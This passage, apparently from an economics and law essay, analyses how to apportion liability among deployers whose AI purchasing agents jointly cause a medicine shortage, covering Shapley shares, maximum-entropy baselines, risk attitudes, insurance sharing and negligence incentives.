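where m is a reference measure, a set of starting weights for the actions. With no facts to fit, p is simply equal to m. If the court gives caution and aggression a weight of ½ each, dividing aggression into two options only splits its half into two quarters. B still owes 4.25 million.

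This deals with the duplicate, but the court must still choose the reference measure m. Karbelkar (1986), in *On the axiomatic approach to the maximum entropy principle of inference*, suggests treating the starting distribution as a description of the coordinate system rather than as the kind of information measurements provide. That suits physics, where the structure of a problem often indicates the natural coordinates, but a court has no similar basis for deciding whether to measure orders in weeks or in orders per year. When there are no other facts, the choice of reference measure determines the shares, so a regulator should set the measure before any harm occurs.

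A court could also count two actions as one if they produce the same harm whatever the other deployers do. This removes the duplicate wholesaler without the need to choose weights for individual contract terms. It also settles the dispute over weeks and orders per year, if every order above four weeks is equally harmful. But if harm rises steadily with the size of the order, no two sizes have the same effect. The court would then have to group order sizes into bands, and the choice of bands would affect the shares, as the choice of units did.

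Grouping by effect can also bring back the problem of split claims. Suppose aggressive ordering through the wholesaler that B did not use would have added only $0.1 million in delivery costs. If the victims claim for the shortage and the delivery costs together, the two aggressive options have different effects and count separately, so B owes $2.80 million. If they claim for each loss separately, the two options count as one in the claim for the shortage, and B owes $4.20 million in total, which is $1.4 million more.

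The most practical solution is for the law to define the admissible actions. A regulation could divide orders for a scarce medicine into those that cover up to four weeks of need and those that cover more, and assign each category a weight. B could then list as many wholesalers as it liked without changing its share. The categories would be somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are, but deployers would know them in advance.

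A legal definition would also make the baseline reflect wrongdoing. If the rules forbade both deployers from ordering aggressively, caution would be the only admissible action, and the shares would again be 5 million and 7 million. If A's contract allowed either kind of order and B's allowed only caution, the baseline harm would be 1 million, and A would owe 2.5 million and B 8.5 million. When a court treated what each contract allowed as the default, A paid nothing and B paid 10 million. A pays something under the maximum-entropy baseline because its contract also allowed a less harmful choice, which it didn't take.

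Once the categories are defined, someone still has to decide which of them belong in the set. Suppose each deployer could also have switched its agent off. In the earlier figures, the harm is 11 with both off, 9 with A aggressive and B off, and 8 with B aggressive and A off. Suppose it is also 6 with A cautious and B off, and 5 with B cautious and A off. If each deployer's three actions are equally likely, the baseline harm rises from 4.5 to 6.33, and the shares fall to 2.67 for A and 3 for B. Switching off is technically possible and may breach no contract, but a hospital group has duties to its patients. Before it could calculate any share, a court would have to decide whether those duties allowed the group to stop ordering the medicine.

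## Does a maximum-entropy baseline still work when deployers differ in their attitude to risk?

With a uniform baseline, A's standalone harm is 7 million dollars, the average of 2 million if B is cautious and 12 million if B is aggressive. A deployer that cares only about average losses would treat an even chance of losing 2 or 12 million the same as a certain loss of 7 million. A small hospital group would find it much worse, because a loss of 12 million might ruin it. If deployers set up a cost-sharing scheme in advance, such a group might want the scheme to reflect its own aversion to risk.

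No published paper appears to examine how this would affect a maximum-entropy baseline. Yang (2023) remarks in *A Partial Order for Strictly Positive Coalitional Games* that earlier work on games with random payoffs did not examine changes in the players' attitudes to risk, and Yang's own model gives every player the same attitude. The calculations for A and B below are therefore new, but they rest on well-established theorems. They suggest that the baseline works only if it leaves out the deployers' own attitudes to risk.

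### The sure loss that is as bad as a gamble

A party's certainty equivalent is the sure loss that it finds as bad as a given uncertain loss. The usual way to calculate it assumes exponential utility, which means that a party facing an uncertain loss C tries to keep the average of exp(C/τ) as low as possible. This quantity grows faster and faster as the loss grows, so large losses get extra weight. The certainty equivalent is

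τ ln E[exp(C/τ)]

where E is the average over the possible losses and ln is the natural logarithm. The number τ is the party's risk tolerance, a sum of money that is larger the closer the party comes to caring only about the average. Written for gains instead of losses, the same formula is the entropic risk measure, which *Multidimensional dynamic risk measure via conditional g-expectation* (2010) gives as a typical measure that depends on risk tolerance.

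Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, cites the decision analyst Ronald Howard's rough interpretation of risk tolerance. A party's risk tolerance is about the amount at which it would be indifferent between accepting and refusing a coin toss that wins that amount or loses half of it. If A's tolerance is 5 million, A would barely accept an even chance of winning 5 million or losing 2.5 million.

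Suppose that A's tolerance is 5 and B's is 20. Each deployer's standalone harm is now its certainty equivalent for what the other might have done:

- v({A}) = 5 ln[½ × (e^(2/5) + e^(12/5))] = 9.17
- v({B}) = 20 ln[½ × (e^(4/20) + e^(12/20))] = 8.40

The plain averages were 7 and 8. The harm from both deployers' actual conduct is still 12, because nothing about it is uncertain. If v(∅) also stays at its average of 4.5, the Shapley shares are

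- A: ½ × (9.17 − 4.5) + ½ × (12 − 8.40) = 4.14
- B: ½ × (8.40 − 4.5) + ½ × (12 − 9.17) = 3.36

With plain averages, A owed 3.25 and B owed 4.25. A now owes more than B, although both agents placed the same orders and the same patients went without medicine. The reversal comes from the difference between the deployers' attitudes to risk. If both had a tolerance of 5, B would still owe more, with 3.89 against A's 3.61.

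A's dislike of risk does not seem like a good reason to raise its share of a harm that fell on somebody else. The standalone harm is supposed to measure damage to victims, but 9.17 measures how A would feel about bearing that damage itself. A could also cut its bill by claiming not to mind risk. If the court believed A, v({A}) would return to 7, and A would owe 3.05.

### Two baselines instead of one

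The certainty equivalent can also be written in a form that shows what has happened to the baseline. If p is the baseline distribution, the certainty equivalent equals the largest value, over all distributions q, of

E_q[C] − τ × D(q‖p)

Here E_q[C] is the average loss under q, and D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln[q(x)/p(x)] is the relative entropy of q with respect to p. Mathematicians call this the dual form. A party may replace the baseline with a gloomier distribution, but it must subtract a penalty for departing from the baseline. A low tolerance makes the penalty small, so a fearful party departs further. The distribution that gives the largest value is

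q(x) = p(x) × exp(C(x)/τ) / E[exp(C/τ)]

which tilts the baseline towards the worst outcomes.

| | A, considering B's conduct | B, considering A's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline probability of aggression | 50% | 50% |
| Tilted probability of aggression | 88% | 60% |
| Average harm under the tilted probability | 10.81 | 8.79 |
| Penalty | 1.64 | 0.39 |
| Certainty equivalent | 9.17 | 8.40 |

A therefore weighs B's aggression as if its probability were 88%, while B weighs A's as if it were 60%. These weights reflect how much each deployer dislikes a large loss, not what it believes about the other. Each can agree that the other's chance of aggression was 50%, and no one could use purchasing records to prove either deployer wrong about its own dislike of loss.

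The uniform distribution was chosen for its high entropy, but the tilt lowers that entropy from 1 bit to 0.53 bits for A and 0.97 bits for B. The tilted distribution has the Gibbs form that a court would use if it knew the average harm, with λ equal to −1/τ. A's risk aversion therefore has the same effect as a finding, for which there is no evidence, that the harm averages 10.81 million when A is aggressive.

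A's Shapley share now mixes three sets of weights. When A comes first, the calculation subtracts an average that uses 50% from a figure that uses A's 88%. When A comes second, it subtracts a figure that uses B's 60% from the actual harm. These differences no longer measure only the effect of A's conduct, because the attitude to risk also changes with the coalition.

A court might try to avoid this by settling the probabilities and the attitudes to risk separately, then combining them into one view for the group. *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) proves an impossibility result for such procedures. The baseline has already settled the probabilities for A and B, but their different attitudes to risk are enough to cause trouble.

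### Nobody owns the baseline harm

The 4.5 for the empty coalition was a plain average, while the other uncertain figures were certainty equivalents. To treat them all alike, the court would need a certainty equivalent for v(∅) too, but the empty coalition has no members and so no attitude to risk.

| Tolerance used for v(∅) | Baseline harm | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (plain average) | 4.50 | 4.14 | 3.36 |
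| 25, A's and B's combined | 4.93 | 3.92 | 3.15 |
| 20, B's | 5.05 | 3.86 | 3.09 |
| 5, A's | 6.85 | 2.96 | 2.19 |
| 0, the sum over no members | 12.00 | 0.39 | −0.39 |

Taken literally, the theory gives the empty group in the last row a risk tolerance of zero, because a group that shares risk efficiently has a tolerance equal to the sum of its members' tolerances. As τ falls towards zero, the certainty equivalent approaches the worst possible loss, which is 12. The attributable harm is then zero, the victims recover nothing, and A pays B 0.39 million.

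No choice of risk attitude for v(∅) restores the original order. With two deployers, A's Shapley share always exceeds B's by v({A}) − v({B}), which is 0.77 million in every row. The choice affects only how much of the harm the victims bear.

### Who should carry the swings?

Differences in attitude are a nuisance for attribution, but in insurance they are a reason to trade. Karl Borch worked out the basic theory in the early 1960s for insurance companies that insure one another. Aase (1993), in *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Syndicate*, states Borch's theorem as a condition on every possible outcome:

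kᵢ uᵢ′(yᵢ) = the same number for every party i

Here yᵢ is what party i has left in that outcome, uᵢ′ is the value the party puts on one more dollar, and kᵢ is a fixed weight that reflects how good a deal that party got. If the condition failed, some party would value relief in a bad year more than another party would mind providing it, and both could gain from a further trade.

With exponential utility, each party carries a share of the total loss equal to its risk tolerance divided by the sum of all parties' tolerances, and the parties settle the rest with fixed payments. *Pricing, Hedging and Optimally Designing Derivatives Via Minimization of Risk Measures* (2007) derives the same proportions for a wider family of risk measures. Aase shows that at any efficient division, the group's tolerance is the sum of its members' tolerances. If one member cares only about its average loss, its tolerance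 is infinite and it should carry all the risk.

In the surge market, A and B cause a harm of 60 million with probability 0.2. After a surge, the Shapley value charges A 25 million and B 35 million. If their risk tolerances are 5 million and 20 million, the certainty equivalents of these charges are 17.09 million for A and 13.37 million for B, or 30.45 million in total. Under the efficient division, A pays one fifth of the harm, or 12 million, and B pays 48 million. The total certainty equivalent then falls to 27.50 million, the same as for a single firm with a tolerance of 25 million that bears the whole harm.

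B would need a fee of at least 8.64 million a year to be no worse off after taking on another 13 million, even though the extra cost averages only 2.6 million a year. A would pay up to 11.59 million a year. B would refuse an agreement that moved the risk to B but kept the average payments at 5 and 7 million, because it would raise B's certainty equivalent from 13.37 to 19.40 million.

Trade also gives the parties common weights. Before the deal, A weighs a surge as if its probability were 97%, and B as if it were 59%. Afterwards, both weigh it as if it were 73%. In Aase's market equilibrium, prices are based on these shared weights, so A would pay 0.73 × 13, or about 9.5 million a year.

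This does not rescue the common baseline, because a surge differs from the conduct that the baseline describes. A and B can write a contract that pays out when a surge occurs, since everyone can see whether it has, but no contract can depend on what B would have ordered in place of its actual order, which nobody will ever observe. After the harm, the even chance of 2 or 12 million only weights hypothetical cases, and A never bears the result of an actual draw. Before the harm, B's conduct is a real risk to A, but a contract could then refer to what B actually orders.

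Efficient risk sharing can also work against attribution. *Optimal Risk Sharing in Society* (Aase, 2022) presents the mutuality principle as a main message of the theory. Under this principle, what each party ends up with depends on the total loss, not on whose loss it was. A would pay a fifth of any shortage in the pool, including one that B alone had caused. Pools are meant to share losses this way, but a liability rule that did so would ignore causation, so the fixed payments would have to reflect who causes what.

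Baton and Lemaire (1981), in *The Core of a Reinsurance Market*, show how such payments might work among three insurers whose claims are equally risky and average 1.2 each. The insurers' risk tolerances are 3.3, 1.7 and 10, so the third takes two thirds of every claim. In return, the first must pay it between 0.39 and 0.61 and the second between 0.82 and 1.47, and together they must pay between 1.22 and 1.45. Outside those limits, some insurer or pair of insurers would do better by leaving. Baton and Lemaire prove that suitable payments always exist when claims are independent and utilities are exponential.

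### When a sure payment leaves the risk alone

Exponential utility makes these calculations easy because a sure payment never changes how a party values a risk. Suijs and colleagues express this as a condition on the certainty equivalent m:

m(d + X) = d + m(X)

for any sure amount d and any random amount X. If every party's preferences have a certainty equivalent that meets this condition, a coalition's value is simply the largest total of certainty equivalents that its members can reach by sharing the risk. The game with uncertainty then has a division in the core exactly when the ordinary game with those values does. Suijs and Borm (1999), in *Stochastic cooperative games*, prove the same equivalence for convexity.

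In *Insurance Games*, Suijs (1999) applies the method to insurers and their customers. Customers may pass risk to insurers but not to one another, so a customer's loss is divided only between that customer and the insurers, in proportion to their risk tolerances. Two deployers would face the same restriction if the law let them buy insurance but barred them from insuring each other.

Many other preferences do not meet the condition. Suppose a deployer has 16 million, and its utility is the square root of its wealth in millions. An even chance of losing nothing or 12 million gives it an average utility of ½ × (4 + 2) = 3, the same as having 9 million for certain. The certainty equivalent is therefore a loss of 7 million. If the court first orders the deployer to pay 3 million for something else, the certainty equivalent of the same gamble becomes a loss of 7.70 million, because the deployer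 is poorer and so more averse to the risk.

The court's calculation would then be circular, because it needs the deployer's standalone harm to calculate the deployer's share, but the standalone harm depends on how much the deployer has to pay. Each coalition no longer has a single amount of money that its members can divide dollar for dollar. Baton and Lemaire point out that insurers in this position must bargain over abstract constants, like the weights kᵢ in Borch's theorem. With exponential utility, they can bargain over money.

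Sometimes a party's exact attitude to risk is unknown. *Stochastic cooperative games of risk averse players* (Ryzák and Černý, 2024) uses second-order stochastic dominance, which ranks one gamble above another only if every risk-averse party would agree. This avoids asking A and B for their risk tolerances, but it leaves many gambles unranked, so there is no certainty equivalent. For uniformly distributed payoffs, the paper relates its version of the core to the cores of two ordinary games, but a court would still have no single table of harms to put into the Shapley formula.

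Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee sensible results either. A party that judges risk only by a quantile meets it fully. If that quantile is the loss the party exceeds in one year out of four, the party would value the surge harm at zero, because surges happen in only one year out of five. Grabisch and Lorenzini note that when members judge risks by quantiles, the most risk-loving member's quantile determines the coalition's value. A pool could then remove a harm of 60 million from its books by assigning it to the member that ignores it.

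Robert Wilson's 1968 theory of syndicates concerns when a group that shares risk can act like one decision-maker. A and B can act like one with a risk tolerance of 25, because they have exponential utility and agree about the probabilities. Linear contracts, in which each member takes a fixed fraction of the total and a fixed payment, are central to the theory. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983), in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, corrected Wilson's main result by showing that such contracts are sufficient but not necessary when members' beliefs differ.

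### Charging for average harm and insuring the rest

The simplest fix is to use plain averages for every figure and let the deployers handle the risk themselves. The shares return to 3.25 and 4.25, or to 5 and 7 under the cautious baseline. A can buy insurance if it wants to avoid a large bill. Borch's theory supports treating risk separately from average shares, because with exponential utility the efficient way to divide the variation in cost depends only on the deployers' risk tolerances, whatever each owes on average.

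A could object that this approach leaves out the real cost of risk. Even when A and B share the surge risk efficiently, they would pay up to 27.50 million a year to avoid it, although the harm averages only 12 million. But most of that gap exists because the pool is small. If an insurer with a risk tolerance of 1 billion joined them, the figure would fall to 12.28 million. The remaining 0.28 million above the average harm is a cost of doing business, and A has no obvious right to pass its share on to B.

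Large companies may not need the insurance. Smith reports that decision analysts have put firms' risk tolerances at about a sixth of the book value of their equity. By that rule, A would have equity of $30 million and B $120 million. Smith argues that managers should instead serve the shareholders, each of whom bears only a small part of the risk. A shareholder who has a personal tolerance of $50,000 and owns one ten-thousandth of a company would want the company to have a tolerance of $500 million. If A and B both had that tolerance and v(∅) were at its average, the shares would be within $5,000 of $3.25 million and $4.25 million.

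That argument covers risks unrelated to the rest of the economy, and it does not fit every deployer. Smith notes that even a firm that cares only about average outcomes may hedge because of bankruptcy costs and expensive outside finance. A charitable hospital group has no shareholders to spread its losses.

A more serious worry is that A may be unable to get insurance. An insurer can absorb A's bad year if its other customers are having ordinary ones. But if hundreds of hospital groups license the same agent, one faulty update could produce claims from all of them at once, and adding more customers who use that agent would not reduce the insurer's risk. Average-harm shares would still be well defined, but A might find no one willing to insure it against bad years.

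### One public attitude to risk

A regulator could instead choose one risk measure and apply it to everyone. A's own attitude to risk would then no longer affect its share, and v(∅) would be calculated using the regulator's measure. Finance has long done something similar in capital allocation, which divides a company's required reserve among the businesses that make it necessary. Chen, who prices the actions of AI agents for insurance, uses an entropic measure fixed in the contract as the reference case.

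Applied to the whole maximum-entropy calculation, however, this repair has a perverse effect.

| Public tolerance | Baseline harm | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 4.50 | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| 20 | 5.05 | 3.09 | 3.86 |
| 5 | 6.85 | 2.43 | 2.72 |

The more the regulator dislikes risk, the less the deployers pay. The measure puts a higher figure on the harm that might have happened anyway, but the actual harm is still 12 million, so the attributable harm shrinks. In the limit, the regulator assumes that everyone would have done the worst the rules allow, so nobody owes anything.

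The regulator can avoid this by applying the risk measure only to events such as surges and taking plain averages over the agents' conduct. Suppose it values each combination of orders in the surge market by the average harm in the worst quarter of years. With both agents aggressive, that quarter includes every surge year and a few calm ones, so the average is 60 × 0.2 / 0.25 = 48 million. The values of the four combinations become 0, 8, 16 and 48 million, and the uniform baseline gives charges of 13 million for A and 17 million for B. These are four times the charges based on average harm, so a more cautious regulator collects more but divides it in the same proportions.

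Those charges exceed the average harm because they are meant to cover a bad year. They make sense as a reserve or as required insurance cover, but if they were charged as damages, A and B would pay for harm that nobody had suffered.

The choice of measure also affects whether the charges add up to the total risk. Capital allocators often use the Euler method, which charges each business according to how fast the total risk would rise if that business grew slightly. These charges add up to the total if doubling every loss doubles the measured risk, which is true of the worst-quarter average but not of the entropic measure. With a tolerance of 25, the surge harm is 27.50 million under the entropic measure, while Euler charges would total 44.02 million.

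Splitting a claim also lowers its total value under the entropic measure. If the victims divided the 60 million into two equal claims, each would be valued at 9.53 million, and the total would be 19.06 million instead of 27.50 million. Chen addresses a related problem by adding up exposure within an "underwriting boundary", such as one company's payments over a set period. Chen proves that an operator gains nothing by splitting an action into smaller ones inside the boundary, as long as the total exposure captures everything relevant to the loss. The operator may still gain by moving some actions to a subsidiary or into the next period, so the contract has to link those actions too.

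The risk falls largely on patients, who never chose A's tolerance or B's. The regulator's measure of risk can at least take the patients' aversion to disaster into account, though A and B might object that it doesn't reflect their own attitudes. How much weight to give that aversion is a political decision, and it can't be derived from entropy or the Shapley value.

### Bargaining over the risk

The deployers could negotiate instead of looking for a common measure. Borch (1962), in *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, argued that participants who simply accept a market price will not generally divide risk efficiently. They would have to negotiate, and he thought the problem was best treated as a cooperative game with many players. *Reciprocal Reinsurance Treaties* compares two insurers to shoppers who hunt for bargains at a sale and then gain by swapping what they bought.

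Bargaining does not require comparable attitudes to risk, because each party only has to know whether it prefers one deal to another. It therefore also works for the deployer with square-root utility. Pratt and Zeckhauser study groups that must agree unanimously on which risk to take and how to divide the result. The unanimity requirement protects every member from a deal that is worse for it than the status quo.

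The difficulty is that A and B need to know what each will owe if the talks fail. The range of 8.64 to 11.59 million for B's annual fee assumes that a court would otherwise charge A 25 million and B 35 million after a surge. If the court would charge them 30 million each, the range becomes 11.43 to 16.50 million. Bargaining can therefore improve on a legal apportionment, but it can't determine what that apportionment should be.

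Bargaining also favours the party that minds risk less. If A and B split the gain equally, A would pay 10.11 million a year for cover that costs B an average of 2.6 million. This is no more unfair than any other insurance that a risk-averse customer buys from the only seller, but the payment is a poor measure of who caused a shortage. Because the victims take no part in the talks, a court should let the deal bind only A and B.

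Of the three repairs, charging for average harm is the best fit for apportioning liability. A public measure is useful for setting reserves, and bargaining is useful for transferring risk once each deployer knows its share. If deployers are charged for average harm, the maximum-entropy baseline works as it did before and still depends on the list of admissible actions.

### Harms too large to price or to pay

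Exponential utility gives strange results when a harm is rare and enormous. Suppose a $1 billion harm has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. The average harm is $1,000, but the certainty equivalent is $931 million for A and $724 million for B. Making the disaster a thousand times less likely would reduce A's figure only to $896 million. The certainty equivalent depends mostly on the size of the worst case, so reducing the probability of that case changes it little.

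If the harm has no upper limit, a party may have no finite certainty equivalent. Suijs and colleagues give an example in which the loss follows an exponential distribution, a common model in which larger losses are steadily less likely. A party's certainty equivalent is then infinite when the average loss exceeds its tolerance. With an average loss of 6 million, B's certainty equivalent would be 7.13 million, but A would find the gamble worse than any sure loss. The Shapley formula would then give A an infinite bill and B an infinite credit.

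Unbounded losses also complicate other ways of valuing risk. *Counter-monotonic Risk Sharing with Heterogeneous Distortion Risk Measures* (2024) studies parties that give extra weight to some outcomes, each in its own way. When losses are bounded, a division is efficient if and only if it minimises the total of the parties' risk values. When losses are unbounded, a division that minimises the total is still efficient, but others may be too.

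Average harm usually remains finite and changes in proportion to the probability. For a catastrophe, though, an annual charge of $1,000 would look far too small, and it would depend on a probability that nobody can estimate from experience. The estimate could easily be too low by a factor of 100. A regulator could reasonably restrict the action itself, or require cover for the full amount, before discussing how to divide the cost.

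No company can lose more than it has, so poor deployers treat large losses differently. If A has only 6 million, it treats a harm of 12 million as a loss of 6 million. Its certainty equivalent under the uniform baseline then falls from 9.17 million to 4.39 million, which would cut its share from 4.14 million to 1.75 million and raise B's from 3.36 million to 5.75 million. B would pay more because A is poor, even if A paid its share in full. If the shares were based on average harm to the victims instead, A's assets would not change them and would affect only how much of A's share could be collected.

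Insurance helps only if the insurer can pay. Under the efficient division of the surge risk, B owes 48 million after a surge. If B has only 30 million, A will have spent years paying for protection that fails when A needs it. *Fairness principles for insurance contracts in the presence of default risk* (2020) treats the possibility of default as central to a contract's value, and it uses a given system of prices instead of the parties' own utilities. A regulator that allowed B to insure A would also have to count only what B could pay. If A had 6 million and B had 30 million, they could pay the victims of a 1 billion harm at most 36 million, however the court divided the bill.

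## Do cooperative shares make deployers careful, and can they be computed and trusted?

How liability is divided also affects what deployers do before any harm occurs. If A switches from aggressive to cautious ordering while B stays aggressive, the harm falls from 12 million dollars to 4 million, so society saves 8 million. A saves only its Shapley share of 5 million. The other 3 million goes to B, whose bill falls from 7 million to 4 million.

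The difference matters when caution is expensive. Suppose aggressive ordering raises A's profit by 6 million and B's by 9 million. Each total in the table is the harm plus the profit that cautious deployers give up.

| | B cautious | B aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **A cautious** | 15 | 10 |
| **A aggressive** | 11 | 12 |

The total cost is lowest when A is cautious and B is aggressive. Under the Shapley value, however, A would give up 6 million by being cautious and save at most 5 million, while B would give up 9 million and save at most 7 million. Both therefore order aggressively, which wastes 2 million.

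### Shares that add up exactly

Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) studies a general form of this problem, in which the members of a group choose their own effort and divide a joint result. Its opening theorem, as restated by Rasmusen (1987), is that no contract that allocates the whole output to the members can make them all choose the efficient effort. For harm, the counterpart of such a contract is a rule whose shares always add up to the loss.

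Border gives a short version of the argument in *Moral hazard in teams*. Suppose two deployers, A and B, divide the harm between them, and each one's share depends only on the total. Each weighs its conduct correctly only if its share rises by a dollar for every dollar of harm it adds. Every extra dollar of harm then raises the combined shares by two dollars, so they no longer add up to the harm. Border calls this a "fake proof" because it covers only shares that change smoothly with the total. A complete proof must also rule out shares that jump suddenly, such as a fine above some threshold.

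The theorem doesn't directly cover the Shapley value, which depends on what each deployer did as well as on the total. The Shapley value still falls short, because it averages the 8 million A adds when counted last with the 2 million A adds when counted first.

A maximum-entropy baseline changes that average. With uniform weights, caution lowers A's standalone harm from 7 million to 2 million and the harm A adds to B's actual conduct by 8 million. Caution therefore saves A ½ × 5 + ½ × 8 = 6.5 million, closer to the 8 million it saves society. But A then goes from owing 3.25 million to receiving a credit of 3.25 million. If the court refuses to pay credits, A's reward for caution falls to 3.25 million, less than under the cautious baseline.

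A court could instead charge each deployer the full harm that its own caution would have prevented. In *Joint Tortfeasors*, a survey of the economics of shared liability, Kornhauser and Revesz (1998) attribute this rule to Miceli and Segerson and note that it leads to efficient care but can collect more than the victim lost. With the profits above, A would choose caution to avoid a charge of 8 million, and B would order aggressively and pay 4 million. The outcome with A aggressive and B cautious is also stable, but it costs 11 million instead of 10 million.

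The rule collects more than the harm only when both deployers are aggressive. That would be the cheapest outcome if aggression were worth 9 million to A and 11 million to B. Together they would then pay 18 million for a harm of 12 million. The extra 6 million could go to a public fund, but a refund that grew with the deployers' bills would again weaken their incentive to be careful.

Deployers might also share the cost of caution. With the original profits, A's becoming cautious costs A 1 million and gains B 3 million. B could pay A 2 million to order cautiously, and both would benefit, though competition authorities might object to rival buyers agreeing to buy less.

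Such agreements are harder to sustain in a large group. *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan, 2022) studies firms that can pass contamination or data breaches to their partners. When firms know only their own costs, they have a clear incentive to share security costs across the whole network. When costs and precautions are public, there may be no stable way to share the costs, because a firm can benefit from the others' precautions without paying. The paper's variant of the Shapley value is easy to compute and needs agreements only between direct partners, but it can be impossible to use when firms with similar costs form dense clusters. A market in which every buyer draws on the same stock looks much like one dense cluster.

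### What a negligence standard adds

Under negligence, a deployer pays only if it took less care than the law required. Landes and Posner (1980), in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*, found that if the required care is the efficient amount, injurers will take it however the court would have divided the damages. Golding (1982), in *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts With Uncertainty*, gives a proof by contradiction. If two injurers both preferred to be careless, each one's share of the damages, plus the cost of whatever care it took, would have to be less than the cost of proper care. Adding the two conditions would make carelessness less costly for society too, which contradicts the assumption that the required care is efficient.

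For example, suppose aggressive ordering were worth only 1.5 million to A and 3 million to B. It would then be efficient for both to be cautious. Both would prefer aggression only if A's share were below 1.5 million and B's were below 3 million. Those shares would total less than 4.5 million, but the shares must total 12 million, so no division can make both prefer aggression.

With the original profits of 6 million and 9 million, the standard would require caution only from A. If A violated it, A would owe the full 12 million, because B had done nothing wrong. A would therefore be cautious, but B's permitted aggression would still cause 4 million of harm, which the victims would bear.

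This result depends on joint and several liability. Kornhauser and Revesz explain it with two firms dumping waste in one landfill, where each extra load does more damage than the last. If only one firm is negligent and pays only its proportional share, nobody pays the rest, so the firm has too little reason to take care. Similarly, if A owed only its Shapley share of 5 million, it would rather keep its profit of 6 million, and the victims could not recover B's 7 million.

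Joint and several liability also raises the value of a claim when proof is uncertain. In another of their examples, a victim has lost $100 and has an independent 50% chance of winning against each of two equally responsible defendants. The claim is worth $50 if each defendant owes only its half, but $75 if either can owe the full amount, because a single win then recovers the whole $100. *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* points out that the higher value changes how much care defendants take.

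Strict liability, under which a party pays for harm even if it was careful, does not make the firms in the landfill example careful. This is because each firm shifts part of the cost of its extra waste onto the other, whether liability is joint or separate. Kornhauser and Revesz likewise conclude in *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (1989) that several common-law apportionment rules are inefficient.

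Golding's work also shows that the case for negligence is weakest when injurers know more than the courts. The sharing rule then matters, and letting a party that has paid recover from the others can produce better results. Deployers will usually know more than a court about how their agents behave. If courts and injurers instead share the same imperfect information, courts can usually adjust the standard to get efficient care under any sharing rule. The proofs also assume that injurers care only about average losses, which may not be true of a small hospital group.

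Shared liability can even cause too much care. *Shared Liability and Excessive Care*, by Guttel, Procaccia and Winter, describes two factories beside a lake that can each buy a filter for 6. Contamination costs 10. If one filter would prevent it, neither factory buys one, because each expects to pay only 5. If both filters are necessary, prevention costs 12, which is more than the contamination would. But once one factory installs a filter, the other faces the whole 10, so it installs one too.

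In the medicine example, one deployer's caution reduces the value of the other's, so the main danger is too little care. Too much care becomes the danger when either agent alone would cause the full 12 million in harm. If caution costs each deployer 7 million, it's cheaper overall for both to be aggressive and owe 6 million each. But if A expects B to be cautious, A would owe the full 12 million by being aggressive, so it becomes cautious too. Changing the shares does not help, because a deployer that prevents its own contribution pays nothing, which leaves the other with the whole bill.

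Guttel and colleagues propose two remedies. An "excessive-care defense" would let A pay only what it would have owed if B had taken the efficient amount of care, so A would owe 6 million. Their liability rule would divide the damages among the negligent parties, or among everyone who caused the harm if no one was negligent. With profits of 6 million and 9 million, A would again be cautious and B would pay the remaining 4 million, so the victims would recover their full losses and no more. Both remedies require a court to know how much care was efficient, which depends on both deployers' profits.

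Insolvency weakens all these incentives. Kornhauser and Revesz show that if one firm using the landfill has no money, joint and several liability can make a rich neighbour more careful, because it faces the whole bill. But a neighbour of moderate wealth may find it cheaper to dump freely and lose everything it owns, which they call a "domino" effect. Under separate liability, the same neighbour might have remained careful.

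### Developer or deployer?

A's agent may order badly because its developer trained it poorly or because A failed to supervise it. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model both causes with an expert who uses AI advice before making a risky decision. The developer can secretly invest in accuracy, and the expert can pay for a check that catches some of the errors.

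If the operator (here, the expert) is liable, it checks the advice efficiently, but the developer invests nothing in accuracy because buyers can't see the extra accuracy and won't pay for it. If the developer is liable, it has a reason to invest, but the operator may check too little. The operator can also be too cautious, because it still risks its reputation and knows it won't check.

In the paper's example, a harm costs 20, the risky choice is dangerous 30% of the time, and an unreliable system gives the right answer half the time. Raising the chance that the system is reliable by ten percentage points therefore saves a liable developer 0.1 × 0.3 × 20 × ½ = 0.3. If the operator checked the advice and caught 80% of the errors, the developer would save only 0.06, so better supervision can discourage investment in accuracy.

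Sharing liability weakens both incentives. If A and its developer split A's 5 million equally, each has 2.5 million at stake, though A's conduct raised the harm by 8 million. De Chiara and colleagues find that giving the operator a larger share improves supervision but reduces investment. They also consider excusing an operator that checked the advice, but operators can then check wastefully just to shift liability.

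Their results favour developer liability once the technology is reliable enough that checking adds little. But if buyers can observe accuracy, operator liability produces efficient supervision and investment. Publishing reliable accuracy figures could then partly substitute for liability.

### Gaming the division

Deployers also have reasons to change how many parties a court counts them as. Suppose A divides its purchasing between two subsidiaries without changing its total effect on the market. Before the split, A owed $5 million under the Shapley value, $8 million if charged its full marginal harm, and $6 million under equal shares. The next table shows what the subsidiaries would owe together, in millions of dollars.

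| Effect of the subsidiaries' orders | Shapley value | Full marginal harm | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds half of A's effect | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Neither has any effect without the other | 6 | 16 | 8 |
| Either has A's full effect alone | 4 | 0 | 8 |

In the last row, removing one subsidiary changes nothing because the other would still have emptied the shelves, so a charge for marginal harm falls to zero. The Shapley value limits the gain from splitting to 1 million, which B must pay. Equal shares penalise splitting but reward mergers. If three deployers owe 4 million each and two of them merge, the pair's bill falls from 8 million to 6 million. Counting all companies under common control as one deployer prevents most of this, though courts would have to look past contracts and shell companies to see who is in control.

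The Shapley value can also reward mergers. If B and C get the court to treat them as one deployer, their joint bill falls from 8 million to 6 million. The entire saving comes from raising A's standalone harm from 2 million to 6 million, the figure used when the outsiders coordinate. If the court kept the 2 million figure, B and C would still owe 8 million after merging.

A subsidiary with few assets is harder to deal with, because B or the victims must bear whatever it can't pay. Compulsory insurance or a guarantee from the parent company would address this better than another formula for dividing liability.

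Padding the list of admissible actions changes the shares under a uniform baseline but not under a fixed cautious default. If both A and B list a second, equivalent way to order aggressively, their shares under the uniform baseline fall to 2.33 million and 3 million. The victims then recover 5.33 million instead of 7.5 million, unless fixed legal categories of action prevent the padding.

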